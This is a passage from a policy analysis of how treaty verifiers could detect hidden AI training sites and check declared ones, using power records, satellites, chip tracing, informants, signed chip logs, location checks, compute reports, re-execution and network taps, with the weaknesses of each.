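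Even a very large power load could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI training site. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, enough to power about 75,000 H100s, and the largest reach 500 MW.

The number of candidate sites determines whether inspectors can check them all. A team that visited 1,000 buildings a year could inspect 1,325 large data centres in 16 months, but 30,000 smaller ones would take 30 years. At 100 kW, the candidates include millions of American businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes.

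### What satellites can see

Large data centres are easier to recognise from above because they have to get rid of their heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes cooling equipment as a key feature that makes them discoverable. One site in its catalogue is close to the largest size in the table. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* estimates the site's capacity at 88,000 H100-equivalents and its computing equipment's power at 82 MW. The analysts could tell that one building was running because the satellite photographed each colour a moment apart, so the spinning fans on the cooling towers left coloured smears in the image.

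This success is weak evidence that the same methods would find sites that operators keep secret. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, earlier research and satellite images, then confirms the details with permits and company statements. Few of these sources would cover a secret site.

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the clue is a cooling plant that is unusually large for its building. The computers would fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they produce 10 MW of heat, which generally requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey in which 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Rows of towers beside such a small building would therefore be unusual, but they would not prove that it was a data centre. In a country with a million small buildings,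 3% would be 30,000, though most of those probably have much less cooling equipment than a data centre.

Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

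The best evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four sites are also too few to show that the classifier can't detect small ones, because one that could find half of them would still miss all four one time in 16.

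Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. In a search of a million buildings, even one such mistake per 1,000 buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures from more angles, but these also show only the outside of a building. Thermal images add evidence that a site is operating. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a satellite company's thermal image of a large bitcoin mine. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres and shows heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. An AI data centre has the same equipment, so a thermal image can show that a building uses a lot of power but not what the power is for.

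### Tracing chips to their owners

A verifier can also start from the number of chips in the world and work out how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which combines company disclosures with analysts' estimates. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of these.

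Tracing works this well largely because ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But the owner of a chip often isn't its user, since most leading AI developers rent their chips. Knowing the owner also doesn't reveal which building the chip is in. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's map of sites covered about 15% of the computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. A wider search could find more, because the map included only large sites.

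Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That total sets only a very loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because the chips could be split among ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000. It also goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and if the untraced share stayed the same, the missing capacity would grow just as fast.

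A newer dataset counts chips by country instead of by owner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that Epoch AI based the figures mainly on customs records, which can be used this way because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. An American verifier could use these records to estimate how many imported chips to look for in China. The records would not cover chips made in China, and they show which country a chip entered but not which building it went to.

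Tracing chips by owner is weakest in China, where it would matter most for a treaty between the United States and China. Epoch AI's figures name the large American owners but put Chinese customers in a single group. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared sites. A large surplus could mean there is a hidden site, and would indicate roughly how big it could be. They also suggest asking banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware.

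### People who know about the site

Building and running a hidden data centre takes people, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on three leading AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about a large project, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

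The chance that someone reports a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is then 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A state could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, but even a very small team could include one person who talks. Human sources, unlike satellite images, therefore have no clear minimum site size below which they stop working.

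Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate verification layers, and satellite images as only a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites the main way to find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. This apparent conflict comes mostly from different assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is for an operator who isn't hiding, while Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would still work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues aren't certain that the human layers would either, since each depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

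AI may change how useful human sources are. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of engineers a project needs, and so the number of possible informants, though people would still have to build and maintain the site. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will flood the world with disinformation and might make electronic communications less secure. If both are right, there may be fewer informants, but each could be more useful.

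Intercepted communications are less promising for finding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, and the outside connection carries only modest, occasional traffic. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but can't be used to search a country.

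### Whose cooperation each method needs

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's consent. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Aircraft need access to the suspected state's airspace, which it can refuse. Inspectors can get customs records without that state's help if the exporting country shares them.

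Getting utility records usually requires cooperation from both the utility and the host government. A spy might obtain them instead, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, but a verifier would then have trouble showing the evidence to other countries.

Informants need protection and a safe way to report. Wasil and colleagues describe a US programme that pays informants who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. That programme works because the government wants to hear about violations. If the government is the violator, it can keep employees from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person meetings between verifiers and employees, but the state would have to allow them, and it is unlikely to let verifiers interview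 the staff of a secret site.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without that consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on stronger ones, since the United States would have its own reasons to watch China and vice versa. But a smaller country would struggle to check an accusation based on secret sources.

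### Whether the methods fail together

Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites, power records and informants each miss a hidden site half the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if half of all violators are skilled enough to defeat all three, the verifier will find at most half of the sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. Power records may reveal unusual electricity use at a site that looks like an ordinary building, and satellite images may show unusual cooling equipment at a site with ordinary power use, so the two methods are likely to miss different sites. Hiding from one method can also make another more effective. For example, an operator who generates power on site to avoid the utility produces more heat for a satellite to detect. Baker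 and colleagues similarly expect that hiding a building from satellites would usually cost more and involve more people, any of whom might talk.

State secrecy makes undeclared sites harder to find, because a government that controls the utility, the planning office and the security services can withhold power records and permits and keep informants quiet all at once. Such a government has the least control over satellite images and foreign customs records.

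The methods' false alarms are much less independent, because power records and satellite images can both flag the same innocent building. Cryptocurrency mines and big cold stores both have large steady loads and extensive cooling equipment, and in a cold store the refrigeration plant accounts for both. Adding satellite images to power records would therefore leave many innocent buildings on the list. Evidence about chips is more useful for removing them, because a smelter or a cold store has no reason to buy thousands of AI accelerators. A verifier could start with large steady loads, remove buildings whose owners can explain the load, and compare the rest with chip purchases and informants' reports before asking for an inspection.

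### Sites that someone is hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. If someone does, they think a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart likewise think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips.

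The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written a scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, also estimated how much computing capacity China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the agreement. The group's 80% range, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. Applied to 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

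MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more optimistic. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, a research institute, requires the registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The post considers a violator who spreads a training run over many clusters below that limit. A memory limit that MIRI has since added to the draft would nearly double the violator's costs and require five times as many sites, or tens of thousands in total, each visited by technicians. MIRI argues that whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the initial registration of chips would together make such a network highly unlikely to stay secret.

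That argument is convincing for a very large network but weaker for a single hidden building. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month without needing thousands of technicians or a link to other sites that an inspector might discover. The verifier would still have to find such a site, even though the treaty would forbid it.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on Clymer's analysis alone, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't show. They also say that deliberate hiding needs much more study. Their analysis leaves out what happens after someone finds a site, as well as legal and political obstacles, which could stop a search before it reaches its technical limits.

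The search may also take too long. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the limit long before anyone had compared satellite images with customs records and arranged an inspection. A higher limit would give the verifier more time. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, the search would be needed only once, when the treaty began. Hidden sites could then use only chips made before that date, so a verifier who kept looking would at least be searching for a fixed number of chips.

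## Checking declared sites with meters, chip-based mechanisms and compute reports

When an operator declares a site, the verifier no longer has to search for it, but the declaration may be false. The site may hold more chips than the operator says, the chips may not have done the declared work, or they may have done other work as well. A facility meter is most useful for detecting undeclared extra work. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could describe a violation honestly, such as training on prohibited biological data, and hope that nobody checks. Power readings could not reveal this kind of violation. Chip-based mechanisms, compute reports, re-execution and network taps can address some of these problems, but each requires the verifier to trust different people and equipment.

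### Logs that the chip signs

The most informative record of a chip's work would come from the chip itself. Baker and colleagues describe a log of certificates that record which code and data the chip used and what result it produced. The log depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software writes each certificate and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the certificate came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. An inspector could then trace a finished model back to the code and data that produced it.

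A signature can't stop an operator from deleting a certificate, so the approved software would have to make gaps visible, for example by numbering the entries. Working out what the certificates describe is harder, because an operator could disguise a model's parameters or its training data as something else. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. So far, only a limited open-source version of the log exists.

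The log would also contain trade secrets, so the verifier needs a way to test it without reading it. Some chips offer Confidential Computing, in which both parties encrypt their data and give access only to a program they have agreed on. The chip then signs the program's result. The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

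All of this depends on the security of the chip. Someone who extracts the private key can sign false certificates. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer and factory, which is difficult between rivals. The United States might accept a log signed by an Nvidia chip but not one signed by a Huawei chip, and China might do the opposite. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning about its verification functions.

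### Why an operator can forge telemetry

Nvidia's main monitoring product is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent records the GPUs' power, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

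The operator controls all the software that a reading passes through before it leaves the site, and could change the driver that reads the GPU's counters or replace the monitoring agent with a copy that sends false figures. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because encryption protects the data only after the agent has sent it. False figures can also mislead classifiers that recognise training from telemetry, however accurate they are on real data.

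Fleet Intelligence also includes attestation, in which the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This makes it difficult to pass off altered firmware as genuine. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the GPU's identity and condition, not for the stream of power and utilisation readings, so a GPU could pass the check while the software above it reports false numbers. To prevent that, the chip would have to sign each reading along with the time, so that the operator couldn't resend old readings.

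Software alone can't give older chips these functions, because they require a secret key and circuits to protect it, both built in at the factory. Fleet Intelligence collects telemetry from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. That cut-off is partly a choice about the service. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for a single Hopper GPU as identical, so H100s can sign such checks through other Nvidia software. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters, Blackwell's attestation is more advanced than that of Hopper or of Ampere, the A100's generation.

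### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the chip-based mechanism closest to widespread use. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed reply. If the reply takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance from the server is at most

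d = vt / 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies over fibre within two milliseconds is at most 200 km away. An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's position.

The method is imprecise because networks add delays. A third of a millisecond of unexplained delay equals about 33 km of fibre. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory checks, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Both figures are for this type of check in general, not measurements of Nvidia's tool.

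A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres. That is precise enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not which building it is in. An operator could move a thousand chips from a declared site to a warehouse across town without changing the result. The check also can't show who is using the chip or what it is computing.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because any computer near the landmark could then reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with remote location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by measurable hardware characteristics instead of a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

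Location checks would be fairly easy to introduce. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. FAI reports a successful demonstration on H100s and expects that Nvidia could also locate chips it has already exported.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 1% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered chips, according to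 Voltgrid News. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

The US Congress is considering a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking is feasible. The bill is one of three chip security bills that might become part of the annual defence act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico).

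The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks even if it passes. An early version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists them as one option alongside on-site audits and periodic certification by an American company. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 still treats audits and location checks as alternatives. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. A treaty would face the same problem. A continuous power record would help because the site's load would probably drop when the chips left.

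### Hardware that limits what chips can do

Some chip-based mechanisms would prevent violations instead of recording them. Under offline licensing, a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which the verifier issues only if the chip's log shows permitted work. This would work even at a site the verifier hasn't found, because the chips there would soon become useless.

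A government that controlled the licences could abuse that power by shutting down a rival's data centres during a dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, a small set of the operator's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitored those chips' communications. The verifier could then see every licence but could not refuse any.

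American lawmakers have avoided this kind of control. CAIS Action Fund's defence of the Chip Security Act, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the bill requires neither a kill switch nor geofencing, which would disable a chip outside permitted areas. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would go further, with export rules that favour chips that can measure their own use or that work only in fixed sets.

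Scher and Thiergart prefer a limit on the connections between chips, for example groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users' requests, because text takes up little space. At four bytes a token, a service producing 500,000 tokens a second sends out only 2 megabytes a second. Groups training a model together have to exchange changes to it, and one full set of changes for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours to send at 2 megabytes a second.

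If the limit holds, no group can do a large training run alone. Running at 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to complete 10²⁴ FLOP and 62 years to complete 10²⁶. The verifier wouldn't have to examine any code or recognise any pattern in the power supply. But compression weakens the limit. The groups that trained Covenant-72B compressed their updates enough to exchange them in about 70 seconds over ordinary internet links. So the permitted connection speed would have to be far below an ordinary internet connection's, and it would have to fall further as compression improved.

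Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Funding has been small for hardware on that scale. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s.

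### What developers have to report

A compute report is a developer's own count of the operations used to train a model. US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report the location of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

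The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and since August 2025 its developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't create a register of training runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls below all of these thresholds, though it would be five times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

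A compute report only records what the developer claims, but a verifier can check whether those claims are consistent with each other. Suppose a developer reports using 10,000 H100s for 29 days to perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations. At the usual 40% of peak speed, those chips would have performed 10²⁵ operations, twice the reported figure. There may be an honest reason for the gap, such as hardware failures or inefficient software, but the verifier can now investigate it. A meter could show whether the chips were idle for half the time. If they were busy throughout, the verifier could ask to re-run part of the work and measure how fast it should go.

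### Annual electricity totals

Energy reports cover a whole site instead of one model. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every American data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking nearly nine hours to prepare. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The EIA doesn't say in the notice whether answering would be mandatory.

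The 1 MW threshold corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, enough to complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The survey could give the government a list of most sites of that size. But the EIA would collect the data for energy statistics, not to enforce AI rules, and would publish only combined figures under a federal confidentiality law. The data would also arrive late, because the survey would begin in 2027 with figures for the previous year. The energy used by a training run in January 2027 would first be reported in 2028.

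The EU already requires annual energy reports from data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. American companies disclose much less. A 2024 review of 13 major AI data centre operators, cited in Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company.

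An annual energy total can't reveal training because very different schedules can produce the same total. Suppose a 10 MW site uses 61,320 megawatt-hours in a year. It may have run inference all year at an average of 7 MW, or it may have trained a model at 10 MW for 29 days, completing 10²⁵ FLOP, and averaged about 6.7 MW for the rest of the year. Maintenance or weak demand could easily account for the 0.3 MW difference.

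A total is more useful for checking a site's size. If an operator declares 1,000 H100s, their servers can use at most about 8,760 megawatt-hours a year. Maksimov says 60% to 95% of a data centre's electricity goes to computing equipment. Even at 60%, the site's total shouldn't exceed 14,600 megawatt-hours. If the utility supplied 20,000, the site must contain more computing equipment than the operator declared, or something else that uses a lot of power.

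This check has a wide margin. An efficient site using 95% of its electricity for computing could run nearly 1,600 H100s all year without exceeding 14,600 megawatt-hours. A low total is even weaker evidence of how many chips a site has, because a large site can leave most of them idle. An operator who lies about the number of chips can also lie in an energy survey, so the verifier needs figures from the utility and for any power generated on site.

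Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting mandatory and require operators to report the electricity used for training separately from that used for inference. This is meant to help grid planners, but it would also give an AI verifier a claim to test. The annual figures alone wouldn't reveal a false report, but a meter would if it showed a large synchronised run at a site that had reported no training.

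### Re-running declared work

Re-execution can show that the declared code and data produce the declared model. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. The operator would copy these to a secure computer cluster that both sides trust, along with the code and data used between checkpoints. The verifier would choose some segments of training at random, rerun each from its starting checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

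If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of selecting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 10% of the segments were false, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%, so sampling works best against large deceptions. For a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP divided into 1,000 equal segments, re-running 30 would use 3% of the original computation and take 1,000 H100s about nine days.

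A verifier may re-run a false segment and still not recognise it as false. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so a re-run may differ slightly from the original. The verifier has to accept small differences, which the operator can try to exploit. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also pass by fabricating checkpoints for training that never took place. They propose further tests for this, but list detecting specially designed code and data as an open research problem.

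To re-run work efficiently, the trusted cluster may also need the same kind of chips as the operator, and a hostile designer could have built hidden functions into those chips. Baker and colleagues suggest converting some of the code to run on the verifier's own kind of chip and comparing the results. The verifier could also simulate the operator's chip in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which would limit this to very small tests.

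Verification also requires examining the confidential material inside the cluster. Programs written in advance leak the least information but can't follow up on unexpected findings. Human inspectors can, but they remember what they have seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually combine these advantages, since they could design new tests as they worked and the operator could erase their memory afterward.

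Even perfect re-execution checks only the work that the operator declares. An operator could truthfully declare one training run and do another on the same chips at night. To detect that, the verifier has to know how much the chips did in total, which is why Baker and colleagues pair re-execution with power meters. Re-execution also makes the meter readings more informative, because knowing how much energy the declared work uses allows a much tighter upper bound on hidden computation.

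### Tapping the network between chips

A network tap can record the data that passes between chips, whereas a meter measures only how much power they draw. In the design by Baker and colleagues, taps record a random sample of this traffic, and software compares it with the declared work. During training, the traffic includes the changes that the chips are about to make to the model. Inference on a large model can also create heavy, regular traffic, but without these changes.

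A tap could therefore help identify harmless loads whose power readings resemble those of training. For example, an unrelated program might have a similar power cycle but would send different data.

A tap's position determines which jobs it can detect. Taps between racks are the easiest to install but miss all traffic that stays inside a rack. Taps between chips would capture nearly all traffic, but manufacturers would have to redesign or modify the hardware that carries it, which is proprietary and sometimes packaged together with the chip.

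A tap between servers can't observe a job that fits inside one server. This is a minor weakness for pretraining, because eight H100s would need about ten years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. It matters more for fine-tuning, because the same eight chips could do the computation used to fine-tune Covenant-72B in about three weeks.

Taps are not ready for use. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the software to analyse the traffic as open problems, though they think existing equipment may prove suitable.

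### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods at a site the verifier already knows about.

| Method | What it can establish | What the verifier has to trust | State in late 2026 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility meter | Whether a large synchronised run is likely, and a loose limit on total computation | Its own meter and the wiring it has inspected | Detectors work on simulated sites | Disguised training, filler work, or storage between the meter and the chips |
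| Signed activity log | Which code and data produced a model | The chip's designer, factory and private key | Only a limited version exists | Stolen key, flawed chip or disguised data |
| Telemetry with attestation | Whether the chip's firmware is genuine | The chip's key and, for unsigned readings, the operator's software | Available on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | False readings from software above genuine firmware |
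| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's key and the landmark servers | Covers more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs | Stolen key, or a move within the same region |
| Hardware that limits use | That the chips can't do certain work | The lock, and whoever controls it | Proposals and early research | Broken lock, abuse of control, or better compression |
| Compute report | What the developer claims | The developer | Compulsory in the EU above 10²⁵ FLOP | False or missing report |
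| Annual energy report | Whether the declared size is plausible | The operator, unless the utility confirms it | In force in the EU, proposed in the United States | Different work can use the same total |
| Re-execution | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The secure cluster and its chips | Needs better defences against forgery | Fabricated checkpoints, or work nobody declared |
| Network tap | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Its own tap and the operator's decryption key | Needs new devices and software | Encrypted traffic, or jobs inside one server |

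Governments can already demand compute reports, and Nvidia can check the rough location of some of its chips, but neither method shows what a chip is computing. Methods that could show this in detail still need years of development. Facility meters are between the two in readiness, since the equipment exists but nobody has tested a detector on a real site with a known record of its jobs.

### How the methods fit together

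Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declarations of work are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known sites do no undeclared work and that there are no hidden sites. Each of their technical layers has a method for every task. The layer built around power sensors uses meters, re-execution and chip tracking, along with tests on separate chips to check that declared work follows the rules. The layer built around signed logs would use the logs for the first three tasks and locked chips for the last.

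Methods within a layer support each other but don't serve as backups for each other. If the meter fails, re-execution can't replace it, because re-execution can't detect undeclared work. A backup has to come from a second layer that uses another method for the same task.

A cheating operator will exploit the task the verifier does worst. Suppose a meter and a network tap each miss 20% of undeclared runs at known sites, and their failures are independent. Together they miss only 4%. But if the verifier finds only half of all hidden sites, the operator can use a hidden site and have an even chance of success, which a better meter would not change.

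An operator could also split a violation between tasks, with half of a run at a known site and half at a hidden one, and neither half might reach the alarm threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task at half the overall limit. That makes power monitoring harder, since a meter would have to detect 5 × 10²³ FLOP to enforce a treaty limit of 10²⁴.

Scher and Thiergart arrange their methods in steps. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, then exclude sites that couldn't support a large training run, and check the rest with whatever combination of methods is available. The operator of each remaining site has to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

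The verifier can use the treaty limit to calculate how much of a site's chip time the operator must account for. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁴ operations take about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out one such run. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the site could not break it in a month even if the operator accounted for none of the chip-hours.

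For the final check, Scher and Thiergart rely less on power readings than Baker and colleagues do, and consider bandwidth limits more promising.

### Which methods fail together

Chip-based mechanisms are the clearest case of checks that can fail together. Signed logs, attestation, location checks and licences may all depend on the same private key or on secure boot, so using all four may give little more assurance than using one. An attacker who breaks the shared key or secure boot can forge the log, hide altered firmware and send a false location.

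The same company writes both the compute report and the energy report, so a careful liar will make them agree. Comparing the reports with a utility's bill, a verifier's meter or customs records is a much stronger check than comparing them with each other.

The off-chip layers also share a weak point. Sensor readings and network traffic must be analyzed on trusted chips, and re-execution needs a trusted cluster, so a hidden flaw in that equipment could spoil the results of all three. They also require access to the site, so a government that expelled the inspectors would deprive the verifier of every off-chip method at once. Expulsion would at least be obvious, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

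One protection can also weaken another. Encryption prevents spies from stealing a model as it passes between chips, but it also prevents a network tap from reading the traffic unless the operator shares the key. Filler work protects the grid but can hide training from a meter.

A power meter and a signed log have much more independent weaknesses, since stealing a chip's key doesn't affect the current in the supply cable and disguising the rhythm of training doesn't alter a certificate the chip has signed. Re-execution and metering also combine well, because a false declaration has to describe work that gives the right results when rerun and would plausibly use the amount of energy measured.

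People who know about a violation can strengthen every technical layer. An interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design would normally require several approvals and become known to many people in the company. A state that secretly weakened a chip's security would need those people to stay silent, as well as anyone involved in the forbidden training.

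### What to install first

The argument for starting with chip-based mechanisms is that they give the most direct evidence. They can record the code and data, while a verifier using a meter has to infer the work from electricity use. Baker and colleagues expect chip-based mechanisms to leave the smallest margin of error in the long run. These mechanisms might also cover small uses of powerful models, which could fall within the error of a power reading. Nvidia already sells millions of chips with some of the necessary features, so a verifier might not have to install anything.

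Growth in the chip supply strengthens this argument. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. Secure features in new chips would therefore soon cover most of the world's capacity, even if nobody replaced the old ones.

Baker and colleagues reply that existing security features are probably not robust enough against a determined state, whereas inspectors can add off-chip sensors to the chips already in use. They suggest that chip-based verification may be more realistic in the longer term, after states have started with easier methods. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the easiest to put in place, since these need no new hardware.

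The growth argument also depends on whether the treaty restricts chip production. Such a restriction would slow the arrival of secure chips and leave older ones a large part of the total for years. Off-chip methods matter most for those older chips. Even 9% of future capacity would still include all of today's chips, which would be enough for many forbidden runs.

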